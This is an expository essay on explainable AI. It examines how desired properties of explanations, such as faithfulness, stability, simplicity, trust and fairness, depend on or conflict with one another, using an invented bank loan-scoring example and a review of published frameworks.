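# How the desired properties of AI explanations depend on and conflict with one another

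## What an explanation of an AI system is, and what is asked of it

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because these systems are opaque. A modern neural network computes its output using millions of learned numbers, and reading those numbers does not help someone understand why a bank turned down a particular loan. Researchers have produced many methods for explaining such systems, along with long lists of desired properties, or desiderata. These cover both what an explanation should be (faithful to the model, short, stable) and what it should bring about (trust, fairness, accountability). A designer usually cannot satisfy the desiderata one by one, because some make sense only once others hold, some can be strengthened only by weakening another, and a few provably cannot hold together.

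*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as the information the model provides to the user. A model that is a short formula or a few if-then rules can serve as its own explanation. For a more complicated model, a separate procedure called the explainer takes the model and an input and returns an explanation. Whether the result explains anything depends on who reads it and why. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for software that explains itself, therefore treats explainability as relative to a target group, a context and the particular thing that needs explaining.

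### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from their income, their debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on debt) and their postcode. This invented model is much simpler than a real one, so that a reader can check every number by hand. A typical applicant, who earns £40,000, has a ratio of 30% and lives in the south of the city, scores 70 points. The bank lends to anyone with at least 60. Each extra £1,000 of income adds half a point, and each extra percentage point on the ratio removes one point. A northern postcode removes a further ten points, but only when the ratio is above 40%.

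One applicant earns £32,000, has a ratio of 45% and lives in the north. She loses four points for income, fifteen for the ratio and ten for having both a high ratio and a northern postcode. Her score is 41, and the bank refuses her.

A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Hers might be income −4, ratio −20 and postcode −5. These add up to −29, the gap between her score and the typical applicant's.

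A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. With a ratio of 36% instead of 45%, she would have scored exactly 60 and got the loan.

A *sufficient reason* is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Her income and her ratio together form one, because with those two values she falls short of 60 in any postcode.

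All three explanations are correct, but they name different inputs, and only the attribution includes the postcode. If the bank sends her only the counterfactual, she will not learn that her address counted against her. There is also more than one true counterfactual. For example, she would have got the loan with an income of £70,000 and the same ratio. This accurately describes the model but is bad advice, because raising her income would also lower the ratio if her debts stayed the same, and about £37,300 would then be enough.

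The numbers in an attribution depend on the explainer. SHAP, one of the two best-known methods, starts from the typical applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. (In practice it usually also averages over a sample of background applicants.) Here the order affects only the ten-point joint penalty, which is triggered by whichever of the ratio and postcode switches second, so SHAP assigns five points to each. LIME, the other well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to her. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. Gradient methods take the slope of the score with respect to each input at the applicant's own values. Her slopes are half a point per £1,000 of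 income and minus one point per percentage point of ratio. They don't reflect the ten-point penalty, because she is well past the 40% threshold and a small change in her inputs does not cross it.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations without human subjects, sorts explanations into five types, of which attributions are one. Concept explanations use higher-level notions, such as "financial strain", instead of raw inputs. Example explanations include counterfactuals as well as typical cases. White-box surrogates are simple models, such as small decision trees, that imitate the complicated one. Natural-language explanations are texts that a model generates along with its decision or afterwards. The scheme has no separate type for sufficient reasons, which are closest to surrogates because a sufficient reason works like a rule that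 covers one region of cases.

### What people want from explanations

The widest list comes from *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021). Langer and colleagues found more than 100 publications that present explainability as indispensable for some further goal. From these they extracted 29 desiderata, including acceptance, accountability, usefulness and verification, and assigned each to the people most likely to hold it. Where a publication did not say who those people were, Langer and colleagues relied mostly on common sense.

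Their scheme has five classes of stakeholder. *Users*, here the bank's loan officers, work with the system's output and want a usable system and a sound basis for deciding when to trust it. *Developers* want to check that the model works as intended and to improve its performance. *Affected parties*, here the applicants, care most about fairness and ethical treatment. *Deployers*, the managers who decided to buy or build the system, need it to be legal and accepted by staff. *Regulators* want trustworthy systems and want to know whom to hold accountable when something goes wrong.

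*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that the standards project IEEE P7001 also has five stakeholder groups, but different ones: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The same paper cites an interview study that found that stakeholders do not always fall into clearly distinct groups. Langer and colleagues accept that one person can belong to several classes, such as a loan officer who applies for a mortgage at her own bank.

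The more serious weakness of the list is that little evidence supported it. Langer and colleagues recorded, for each desideratum, whether the publications claiming that explanations help achieve it included a test of that claim. Of the 78 sources for trust, 67 contain no empirical study, two report supporting evidence, three report mixed results and six are inconclusive, for instance because the effect was not statistically significant. The literature thus assumed that explanations promote trust much more often than it showed this. For fairness, 31 sources contain no study and three contain one. For legal compliance, all 35 sources assert the connection without testing it. These counts describe the literature of 2021, and an untested claim may still be true.

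Later work has not supported the simple claim that transparency increases trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reviews experiments and describes the relationship between the two as complex. Detailed explanations can alert people to a system's limitations and so lower their trust. That is a failure if a bank wanted its loan officers to rely on the model more, but a success if it wanted them to notice when not to rely on it. Langer and colleagues describe the desideratum as calibrating appropriate trust, which fits the second aim, though the one-word label "trust" suggests the first.

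The list's 29 items are also of very different kinds. Fairness, safety and privacy describe the AI system, accountability describes the institution around it, and confidence and satisfaction are states of a person. Almost none of the items describe the explanation itself, and an explanation can at best help with most of these goals indirectly, by improving someone's understanding.

### Seven properties of the explanation itself

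Dembinsky and colleagues work from the other end. They leave fairness out because it is a property of the model, and they keep only what someone could in principle measure on an explanation or an explainer. From 362 publications they distilled 41 groups of metrics and seven desiderata:

| Property | What it requires | A failure at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | The explanation reflects the model's true reasoning | The letter blames income when the ratio did most of the damage |
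| Consistency | Repeating the explanation of one case gives the same result | LIME draws new random copies and the order of reasons changes overnight |
| Continuity (input stability) | Similar cases receive similar explanations | Two applicants £10 apart in income get different main reasons |
| Parsimony (simplicity) | The explanation is concise | The letter prints the whole scoring formula |
| Plausibility | The explanation fits what people expect | The stated reason strikes the loan officer as absurd |
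| Coverage | Every case receives an explanation | Self-employed applicants get none |
| Efficiency | The explainer is fast and works with many kinds of model | Each letter takes a day to compute |

Faithfulness has attracted by far the most attention. Eighteen of the 41 groups of metrics address it directly and three more address it in part, compared with two for coverage, two for consistency and one for efficiency. The large number of faithfulness metrics reflects disagreement more than progress, since researchers have no accepted way to quantify faithfulness. Coverage and efficiency need few metrics because it is easy to count missing explanations or time a computation.

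Dembinsky and colleagues designed the seven properties to be as independent as possible but concede that they cannot always be separated. They also propose a rough order of importance, which the table follows. Faithfulness comes first, because without it an explanation can be completely arbitrary. Consistency and continuity follow, since explanations that change without a cause in the model are unreliable. Parsimony and plausibility matter only after these, because they make an explanation easier to understand but don't indicate whether it is reliable. Coverage and efficiency are a bonus. The order may vary with the use, and it is based on argument rather than experiment. The argument for putting faithfulness first is still strong, and their own example illustrates it.

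An explainer that names the same concept for every input gives explanations that are perfectly consistent and continuous, and as short as possible. At the bank, it would be a form letter telling every refused applicant, "Your debt-to-income ratio was too high." Coverage is complete, the letter requires no computation, and most readers would find it plausible. For the applicant from the north, it names the largest contributor. But an applicant with an income of £18,000 and a ratio of exactly 30% scores 59, fails on income alone, and receives the same letter. The letter does well on six of the seven properties but explains nothing. Chen, Subhash and colleagues, in the shorter workshop version of *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, likewise note that a designer who simply minimises how much explanations vary with the input will get a constant and trivial explanation.

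Reviewers disagree about which properties an explanation should have. Subhash and colleagues collected the mathematical definitions in use and found that nearly all fall under four headings: sensitivity, faithfulness, complexity, and homogeneity (explanations are equally good for different groups of people). They explicitly reject plausibility as a property because an implausible explanation either misdescribes the model, which is a failure of faithfulness, or correctly shows that the model reasons badly.

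### One name for several things

Some words also have different meanings in different lists, and "completeness" is a good example. This problem prompted the Harvard survey.

In work on feature attributions, completeness often means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, as −4, −20 and −5 sum to −29. A clearer name for this is *additive completeness*. Elsewhere the word refers to how much of the model's reasoning an explanation captures, and Dembinsky and colleagues treat completeness in that sense as one half of faithfulness. One metric for concept explanations, also called "completeness", compares the accuracy achievable from the concepts alone with the full model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues observe that this metric detects only omissions, and consider the name a poor fit. In the literature on formal axioms, the word can also mean that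 a ranking orders every pair of features. An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, an attribution that put all 29 points on income would be additively complete but would conceal nearly everything about the refusal.

Additive completeness is called summation-to-delta in some papers and efficiency in others. "Efficiency" in this sense comes from the game theory behind SHAP and is unrelated to speed, which is what Dembinsky and colleagues mean by the word.

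"Robustness" is used even less consistently. On Langer and colleagues' list it is a property of the AI system, which should hold up against manipulated inputs. In most papers on explanations it means that the explanation changes little when the input changes a little. Subhash and colleagues also include the effects of changing the explainer's settings and of changing the model, and in one important case a large change in the explanation is desirable. In a well-known test for image explanations, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's learned weights with random numbers and compared the explanations before and after. An explainer that gives much the same picture for both networks cannot be describing what the trained network learned.

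Subset-robustness is the smallest change to the supposedly important inputs that flips the decision. Despite its name, it has little to do with stability. A low value counts as a sign of faithfulness, because a small change to truly important inputs should be enough to flip the decision. For the refused applicant and her ratio, the value is nine percentage points.

The idea that similar inputs should get similar explanations is variously called robustness, stability, sensitivity (with the sign reversed), continuity and, in at least one paper, fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues chose "continuity" to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model. It is safest to call this idea *input stability* and keep *robustness* for the AI system alone. *Retraining stability*, the property that an explanation stays the same when the bank retrains its model on the same task, needs its own name because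 researchers disagree about whether it is desirable at all. Several frameworks include it, but Dembinsky and colleagues leave it out because, they argue, two models can make the same predictions for entirely different reasons, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

Even an agreed term can stand for several reasonable measurements. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), each measure of faithfulness depends on a particular reading of what an explanation claims, and whoever uses the measure has to justify that reading for their purpose. The paper considers a notice that ranks reasons against a standard for approval. SHAP's ranking is favoured if the purpose is to share out joint effects among the inputs, but may be less suitable if the purpose is to direct the reader to the deficiencies that matter for the outcome.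 For example, SHAP ranks the refused applicant's postcode (−5) above her income (−4), yet a high enough income would have got her the loan, while a move to the south would have left her at 51 and still refused.

### How two properties can be related

The statement that two desiderata are "connected" or "in tension" can mean at least five things, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

One property is a **prerequisite** of another when it must hold before anyone can meaningfully pursue the other. If a regulator wants to use the bank's letters to check whether the model penalises northern postcodes, the letters must be faithful. An inspector who read a thousand copies of the form letter about debt ratios would find no mention of postcodes and would clear a model that does penalise northern ones. The relation runs one way, as a faithful letter does not make the model fair. Arguments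 about concepts and use establish prerequisites, and Dembinsky and colleagues' case for putting faithfulness first is one such argument.

**Logical implication** is stricter because any explanation with one property must also have the other. For example, an explanation might be required to give attributions such that resetting any set of inputs to typical values changes the score by exactly the sum of their attributions. Since "any set" includes the set of all inputs, an explanation that meets this requirement is also additively complete. The refused applicant has a neighbour across the river with the same income and ratio but a southern postcode. The neighbour scores 51, and attributions of −4, −15 and 0 meet the requirement for every set, so they sum to the total gap of −19. An additively complete explanation can still fail the requirement. The refused applicant's SHAP values sum correctly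 to −29, but resetting her postcode alone changes her score by ten points, not the five attributed to it.

A **measured influence** is one found by experiment. The bank might show attributions to half of its loan officers, withhold them from the other half, and compare how often each group follows the model when it is wrong. The result would be a fact about those officers and those explanations, and another bank could find the opposite. Most claims that explanations affect trust are of this kind, so the empty columns in Langer and colleagues' table matter a great deal.

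In a **trade-off**, more of one property means less of another beyond some point. A letter to the northern applicant that lists only her ratio is shorter than one with all three attributions, but it leaves nine of her 29 points unexplained. Up to that point, a letter can be simplified without loss. The postcode has an attribution of zero in the southern neighbour's letter, so the bank can omit it without leaving any points unexplained. Knowing that two properties trade off does not settle how much of each an explanation should have. Philosophers of science met this problem long before computer scientists did. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reports that some of them think the virtues of a good explanation plausibly trade off against one another, and that there may be no privileged way to weight them.

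Finally, an **incompatibility** exists when no explainer can satisfy all the stated properties in every case. Suppose the bank requires each attribution to equal the change in score when that one input returns to its typical value, and also requires the attributions to sum to the total gap. For the northern applicant, the first requirement gives −4 for income, −25 for the ratio and −10 for the postcode. These sum to −39, but the gap is −29. The joint penalty is counted twice, because resetting either the ratio or the postcode removes all of it. No algorithm can meet both requirements for this applicant. The bank has to drop one of them or use a model without the joint penalty, for which both hold.

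## Models of which properties depend on which

Several research groups have drawn diagrams to help designers decide where to begin with a long list of desired properties. The diagrams show the properties in boxes, with arrows between them. The arrows stand for different relations in different diagrams, even though the diagrams look alike, and some arrows fail a simple test.

### From an explainer to a satisfied person

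Langer and colleagues accompany their list of 29 desiderata with a chain of four boxes. An *explainability approach*, such as the SHAP algorithm or a person who explains the system, provides *explanatory information*. This information helps a stakeholder gain some *understanding* of the system, which then affects *desiderata satisfaction*, the extent to which she gets what she wanted. At the bank, the approach might be SHAP and the information the three numbers −4, −20 and −5. The understanding would be the loan officer's grasp of why the model refused this applicant, and the desideratum might be her wish to know when to overrule it.

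A fifth box, *context*, moderates the last two links, meaning that it changes their strength. An officer with ninety seconds per case will probably learn less from the same three numbers than one with an hour. Context also changes the effect of understanding. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec in which explanatory information affected people's judgments of a decision's fairness only when the outcome had violated their expectations. An applicant who expected a loan and got one may therefore not care what the letter says.

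Soundness (faithfulness), completeness and complexity, which are properties of the explanation itself, affect the second link. They are among the characteristics of information that influence whether anyone understands it. On this model, a faithful or short explanation helps with trust or fairness only through what someone understands from it.

That claim makes the chain useful for finding out why an explanation failed. Suppose the bank has installed SHAP and its officers still can't tell when to overrule the model. The bank can first test their understanding, for instance by asking them to predict the scores of invented applicants. If they predict well, better explanations will not help, and the bank has to change something else, perhaps the model. If they predict badly, the bank can check whether the information is of the wrong kind or too detailed. The last thing to check is whether the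 explainer could ever produce the right information.

The understanding box should probably be divided into understanding the explanation and understanding the model. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people used explanations from a working AI system, and found that the two are separate. In one study, most of the experts could pick out the major and minor influences from the charts but did not see how the model arrived at its predictions. Similarly, a loan officer can read "ratio −20" correctly without realising that a northern postcode starts to matter above 40%. Researchers seldom check for this gap. Thirty-three of the studies measured understanding, most often by asking participants whether they understood, and only two used questionnaires to find out how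 participants believed the model worked.

Some desiderata probably don't depend on understanding. If a law obliges the bank to send reasons with every refusal, sending them may satisfy the law even if no applicant reads the letter. Legal compliance is on Langer and colleagues' list, and in this example it follows directly from the second box, without understanding.

The chain can also repeat. A regulator rarely operates a system herself, so a developer may have to extract an explanation and put it in terms she can use. His desideratum, being able to explain the system, must then be met before she can meet hers, which is to assess the system's fairness. His whole chain becomes the first step in hers. Langer and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy of desiderata, although it orders the people involved more than the properties.

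### Being fair and being known to be fair

Langer and colleagues distinguish two facets of satisfying any desideratum. For fairness, the *substantial* facet is whether the system is fair, and the *epistemic* facet is whether a particular person can tell how fair it is.

Either facet can exist without the other. Suppose a regulator considers the ten-point penalty on northern postcodes unfair. If the bank gives her faithful attributions for enough applicants, she can detect the penalty, so the epistemic facet is present even though the model is still unfair. If the bank deletes the penalty and publishes nothing, the model becomes fairer but she can't tell. If the bank keeps the penalty and sends only the form letter about debt ratios, the model is still unfair and she can't detect why.

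Explanations can help people judge whether any desideratum is met (its epistemic facet), but they can bring about only some desiderata (the substantial facet). For autonomy the two facets nearly coincide, because a loan officer who understands a score can decide more independently of it. For compliance with ethical standards, a developer can learn from an explanation that a model breaks a standard, but still has to change the model to make it comply. For trust the two facets can conflict, because an explanation that helps the officer judge the model may lower her actual trust in it.

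The same understanding can also serve one desideratum and damage another. An applicant who knows about the 40% threshold can move a debt into a relative's name for a week, so the transparency that a regulator wants makes the model easier to game. Langer and colleagues also cite their earlier experiment, in which extra information about an automated system for selecting job candidates made it seem more transparent but reduced people's acceptance of it. They therefore want all the stakeholders considered case by case before anyone chooses an explainer. Their model shows where such conflicts arise, but not which desideratum must come first.

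### Sorting desiderata before ordering them

Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) aim to order the desired properties explicitly in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*. They object that surveys present faithfulness, trust and legal compliance as equal targets, although the higher-level goals depend on the more basic ones. A researcher who has to meet all the goals at once has no clear starting point, and a word like "robustness" stays vague until someone specifies what it should support. Zhang et al. therefore recommend choosing a few desiderata for one situation, ordering them, and looking for the first one that nobody yet knows how to achieve.

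Their raw material is a vocabulary of about fifty desiderata from a literature search, which they sort along three axes:

| Axis | Question it answers | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What does the desideratum constrain? | The AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, people, institutions |
| Functional role | Why does anyone want it? | Knowledge, guidance for action, protection from harm, psychological experience, moral or legal justification |
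| Mode of justification | On what grounds can someone demand it? | Measurement or proof (descriptive), usefulness as a means (instrumental), ethical or social values (normative), rules that govern other requirements (meta-normative) |

The first axis helps prevent the common mistake of trying to fix an unfair model by rewriting its explanations. The third helps prevent trade-offs between considerations that don't have equal standing, such as weighing a small gain in accuracy against an ethical obligation without a moral argument for doing so.

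Most desired properties fall into several categories, so Zhang and her co-authors grade each property's link to a category as strong, intermediate or weak. They link fairness strongly to the AI system, to protection from harm and to meta-normative justification. They include meta-normative justification because some formal definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other, and a higher-order judgement has to settle which one applies. They also link fairness to action, though less strongly, because fairness tests guide developers in revising a model.

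Computer scientists and philosophers assigned the grades together and discussed disagreements until they agreed. The result depends heavily on their judgement. Fairness and effectiveness each have a link of some strength to all fourteen categories, so the axes alone can't determine where either belongs in an ordering.

The ordering takes three steps. In the first, experts choose their ultimate goals and draw arrows to them from whatever those goals require. An arrow from A to B means that A is a prerequisite of B. Zhang and colleagues stress that prerequisites can be epistemic, technical or interactional, and that an arrow need not represent strict logical or causal dependence.

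In the second step, the experts judge how feasible each desideratum is, using four criteria. *Epistemic accessibility* requires a clear, properly analysed definition, and *formalizability* requires a formal version, such as a formula. *Algorithmic implementability* requires a computational method for achieving the desideratum, and *evaluability* requires a way to measure how far it holds. At the bank, simplicity does well on all four, since the bank can define it as the number of reasons in a letter, cap that number at two and count the reasons in each letter. Understandability fails the first criterion until someone decides what an applicant should be able to do after reading the letter.

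A desideratum is *operationalizable* if it meets all four criteria and *mechanism-dependent* if it needs a new mechanism in the model, the explainer or an institution. The third level, *downstream*, covers goals that may be out of reach because their prerequisites are not yet feasible. Explanations may contribute to these goals but cannot currently achieve them alone.

The third step turns the gaps into research tasks. Most of these tasks come from the mechanism-dependent level, and the target axis helps identify who should work on them, such as computer scientists for a missing algorithm or lawyers for a missing standard.

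### One graph for oversight and one for audits

Zhang and colleagues apply the method to two situations. In the first, an organisation that uses an AI system wants a human overseer to reject malicious inputs and correct the system's errors. The two final goals are responsibility and performance. For responsibility, they adopt four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must know enough about the situation, control her own conduct, be able to change the outcome, and have intentions that fit her role. They translate these conditions into requirements for explanations, including being understandable, suited to the context and usable for action.

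The path to performance is the easiest to follow. It begins with input stability, which they call the robustness of explanations. Input stability supports the robustness of the AI system, which in turn supports resilience, their joint term for security and safety. Resilience then supports performance. At the bank, this would mean that similar applicants must get similar explanations before the model can withstand disturbed inputs, that the model must withstand those inputs before it can be secure, and that it must be secure before the bank's decisions can improve.

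They judge that faithfulness, both kinds of robustness, simplicity, monitoring and actionability (whether an explanation gives people something to do) all have workable tests or methods. "Chronology", a preference for more recent causes, has formal definitions but few algorithms, because most explainers do not represent causes. Effectiveness and understandability still lack precise definitions.

Solving the parts separately may not be enough either. Researchers mostly use feature attributions for the feasible properties, but concept explanations suit actionability better, and getting the two to work together is a further problem. So a property can be feasible alone but difficult to achieve alongside others, and the three levels do not reflect this difficulty.

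The second situation is a mandatory audit before a system may enter the market. The final goals are legal compliance and informed consent. The first three desiderata are that explanations must be accessible, help the auditor discover things about the system, and be understandable. All three support every system-level property, and every system-level property supports every institutional goal. One path runs from understandability through resilience to legal compliance. An auditor has to understand what the explanations show about the bank's model, then the model has to be resilient, and then it can comply with the law.

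Most system-level properties have established measurements that do not involve explanations. Zhang and colleagues find that the field largely lacks an account of how explanations could demonstrate or certify those properties. Fairness is the exception, because earlier work has mapped explanation techniques to formal definitions of it. They want similar mappings for privacy and robustness, and they want regulators to work with researchers on the minimum requirements a system must satisfy. They envisage an audit report that lists the evidence, assumptions and limitations behind each claim.

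### Testing the arrows

In the first step of their method, Zhang and colleagues state as a general rule that desiderata for explanations presuppose desiderata for the system, which in turn rest on human and institutional ones. The graphs in their two applications have the opposite order, with explanations at the bottom, the system above them, and human or institutional goals at the top. Following the rule literally would reverse most of the arrows in these graphs.

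The rule does make sense as an order of reasons. The bank wants stable explanations because it wants a sound model, and it wants a sound model because its customers and the law require one. The graphs give an order of work, which can be the reverse. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a paper on designing experiments about trust, makes a similar reversal explicit in a diagram connecting the data, the model, the explainer and the user. Bias travels in the direction of the arrows, while trust grows in the opposite direction as the user interacts with the outputs. Zhang and colleagues do not make this distinction, and they define an arrow only once, as a prerequisite.

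The first arrow on the oversight path fails even in the direction the graphs give it, because a system can be robust with no explanation at all. An engineer can check the bank's model just by running it. A northern applicant who earns £40,000 and has a ratio of 39% scores 61 and gets the loan, but with a ratio of 41% she scores 49. The model is fragile there, since a change of two percentage points lowers her score by twelve points. The engineer can reduce this weakness without an explainer by phasing the penalty in, one point for each percentage point above 40%, so that the same change lowers the score by three points.

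Input stability would not have helped her much. A gradient explainer gives the same slopes at 39% and 41%, so its explanations are stable but don't show the jump she was looking for.

The last arrow on the path, from security to performance, is also questionable, because a model with poor security can still make excellent decisions as long as nobody attacks it. Security is a prerequisite of performance only if "performance" includes performance under attack. The arrow from the system's robustness to its security is much more convincing, since an attacker can exploit a model that small disturbances disrupt.

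Perhaps the arrows concern knowledge. Zhang and colleagues give this reading some support by classifying resilience as protective in the oversight graph but epistemic in the audit graph. The audit path would then begin with the claim that an auditor must understand the explanations before she can establish whether the model is resilient, which is much more plausible than the claim that the model's resilience depends on her understanding.

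The claim is still too strong in general, because she could stress-test the model instead. Explanations become a prerequisite when she has no other way to examine the model, for instance because the bank will not let her run it. They are also hard to do without if the model has hundreds of inputs and she doesn't know which ones to vary. The dependency holds in Zhang and colleagues' scenario largely because they specify that the auditing organisation relies on explanations for its information.

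The epistemic reading also causes a problem later in the path. Langer and colleagues' epistemic facet is fully satisfied when an auditor can tell that a system is *not* resilient, but such a system should fail the audit. Approval requires both that the system is resilient and that someone can show it. A corrected graph would have separate boxes for the substantial and epistemic facets of resilience, each with an arrow to approval. Good engineering would lead to the substantial box, and explanations or stress tests would lead to the epistemic one.

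This repair doesn't work as it stands for the oversight graph, where resilience means actual protection from harm. The arrow makes more sense if "the system" includes the loan officer as well as the model, because explanations can then affect how safe the system is. An officer who gets erratic explanations for similar applicants may be unable to tell a real anomaly from noise and may let errors through. The arrow then describes a possible influence on the officer and model as a team, which an experiment could measure, rather than a prerequisite.

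Some arrows in the audit graph are wrong on either reading. In the graph, every system-level property supports every institutional goal, so informed consent depends on the model's performance. But an applicant can give informed consent to the use of a mediocre model if the bank tells her how often it is wrong.

A mistaken arrow has practical consequences because the framework may treat a goal as unattainable when its prerequisites are infeasible. If researchers found no way to make explanations stable, the oversight graph would imply that robust and secure systems were also unattainable, a conclusion engineers would probably doubt.

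Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as conceptual models that combine the literature with their own interpretation. They acknowledge that the classification and the arrows rely on expert judgement, that other experts could reach different and equally valid graphs, and that nobody has validated the framework on a large scale. They propose to test the arrows by asking experts and running annotation studies. Agreement among experts would show that a graph is not idiosyncratic, but a single robust system without an explainer would refute an arrow meaning that robustness requires explanations, however many experts agreed on it.

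### Other things an arrow can mean

Prerequisites are only one way to connect desired properties. The table shows what an arrow between explanations and fairness at the bank would mean in four kinds of model.

| Kind of model | What an arrow from explanations to fairness claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency graph | Nobody can meaningfully pursue fairness without adequate explanations | A bank that removes an unfair penalty without using an explainer |
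| Requirements catalogue | Adding explanations can be expected to help or harm fairness | Projects in which the expected effect did not appear |
| Review of harms | Some explanation method has damaged fairness in at least one setting | An error in the reported case |
| Model fitted to user data | Loan officers who see explanations rate the model as fairer, by an estimated amount | A large sample in which the amount is close to zero |

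The last three claims could all be true of the same bank.

Requirements catalogues come from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system should do before anyone builds it. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) presents one for explainability, based on a literature review and workshops with experts. It records whether explainability tends to help other qualities of a system, harm them or do both. It can do both to usability, because an explanation that helps one user is clutter for another. Designers can use an entry to spot a side effect, but the entry doesn't give the size of the effect or imply that any other quality requires explainability.

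*How Explainable Is Your System?* (Deters et al., 2024) comes from the same field but takes a different approach. It works towards a quality model, which divides a broad quality into narrower ones until it reaches something measurable. In such a model, a line from "explainability" to "faithfulness" would mean that faithfulness is part of explainability. This tree structure helps with evaluation, but it is not designed to show conflicts between branches.

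Design principles also link requirements to the means of meeting them. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, derive five requirements for explanations from theory and from interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, then divide each requirement into two principles for meeting it.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) deals only with conflicts. It covers five aspects of trustworthy AI: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (a model's ability to report how unsure it is). For each of the ten pairs, Cresswell looks for published cases in which a method for one aspect harmed the other. For example, one widely used privacy method adds random noise while the model learns, to hide the details of any individual in the data. Saifullah and colleagues found that this severely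 reduced the faithfulness of explanations across many kinds of model and data.

Cresswell reports harm in both directions for every pair, which would make twenty arrows. His discussion supports nineteen, because for fairness and explainability he describes only how explanations harm fairness. He considers only roughly one technique per aspect, and argues that conflicts must be common if such a narrow search finds them in every pair. This is reasonable evidence that designers should check for side effects, but it doesn't show how often the harms occur or how large they are. He also deliberately leaves out cases where one aspect helps another. He advises practitioners to measure each harm, since some will be too small to matter.

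Some of the arrows also depend on wording. As evidence that explainability harms robustness, Cresswell cites attacks that alter an input slightly so that the explanation changes greatly while the prediction stays the same. These attacks show that the explanation lacks input stability, but they give no reason to think that adding an explainer made the model less robust.

Since nearly every pair has arrows both ways, Cresswell's diagram has no bottom layer. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' claim that some desiderata come first, because one property can be a prerequisite for another and still be weakened by efforts to achieve a third. For example, a bank may need faithful explanations to audit its model and also find that its chosen privacy method makes them less faithful.

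Models fitted to data replace the expert's judgement with measurements. The usual tool is a *structural equation model*, a set of linked equations that estimates how strongly each variable affects the next. Suppose the bank gives attributions to a random half of its loan officers, then measures how well each officer feels she understands the model and how much she trusts it. The correlations might be 0.5 between explanations and understanding, 0.6 between understanding and trust, and 0.4 between explanations and trust.

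A researcher who accepts Langer and colleagues' chain will draw an arrow from understanding to trust. If she also draws a direct arrow from explanations to trust, the equations divide the total effect of 0.40 into 0.27 that passes through understanding and 0.13 that does not. Another researcher suspects that trusting the model merely makes officers feel that they understand it, so she reverses the arrow between understanding and trust. In her causal model, none of the 0.40 passes through understanding. Both causal models reproduce the three correlations exactly, because each has three coefficients to fit them with. The random assignment shows that explanations affected both understanding and trust, but not which of the two affects the other. To find out, the bank would have to change understanding by some other means, such as a training course, and see whether trust changes too.

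In their healthcare review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues covered 82 papers but used a looser rule. They recorded a relation between two properties if a quantitative study found a significant correlation, or if qualitative researchers wrote that one property affected the other. A recorded relation may therefore rest on a statistical association or on a remark in an interview. They found 85 relations in 34 of the papers, most of them between how people perceived the system and how they experienced using it.

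Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider too few for meaningful conclusions. With 16 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so these studies will miss most moderate relations and tend to exaggerate the ones they find. Some may also find relations by chance. The mixed-methods studies covered almost seven properties on average, and seven properties form 21 pairs, so a researcher who tested every pair could expect about one significant result even if none of the relations were real. Results also conflict. One study found that senior physicians performed better than junior ones, while another found no significant difference between experience groups.

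What researchers chose to measure also shaped the map. Twenty-five studies examined whether an explanation contained what the user expected, which is close to plausibility, and eight papers connected this to eleven other properties, including trust. Only one of the 82 studies assessed whether explanations correctly reflected the model's reasoning. The map therefore has many arrows from plausibility and hardly any from faithfulness, but one study is too few to show how much faithfulness matters to the people who use these systems.

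## Faithful explanations and short ones

Mathematics can settle some conflicts between properties without experiments or expert judgement, including at least the extreme form of the conflict between faithfulness and simplicity. A simple count shows why that conflict arises.

### Too few short explanations

Suppose the bank recorded only five yes/no facts about each applicant, such as whether she has a northern postcode. That gives 2⁵ = 32 possible applicants. A classifier must accept or refuse each of them, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible classifiers. If an explanation may be at most 20 bits long, about three typed characters, there are fewer than 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible explanations. Even if each one describes a different classifier, they can exactly describe fewer than 0.05% of the possible classifiers.

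An explanation of 32 bits is always enough, because it can list the classifier's 32 decisions in order. Most classifiers need nearly that many bits, since fewer than one in eight has an exact explanation of 28 bits or less. A cleverer notation would change which classifiers get short explanations, but not how many do.

Shortness conflicts severely with exact faithfulness, but much less with faithfulness that allows a few mistakes. If an explanation may get one of the 32 applicants wrong, it can serve for 33 classifiers instead of one, and the 20-bit explanations could cover up to 1.6% of all classifiers. With two mistakes allowed, they could cover up to 26%, and with three, the count no longer rules out covering all of them.

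Most of the 4.3 billion classifiers are also arbitrary lists of decisions that no bank would use. "Refuse anyone with a high ratio" is one of the few with a short, exact explanation. Such classifiers are rare, but we can't infer from that whether a given bank's model is one of them.

### The complexity gap

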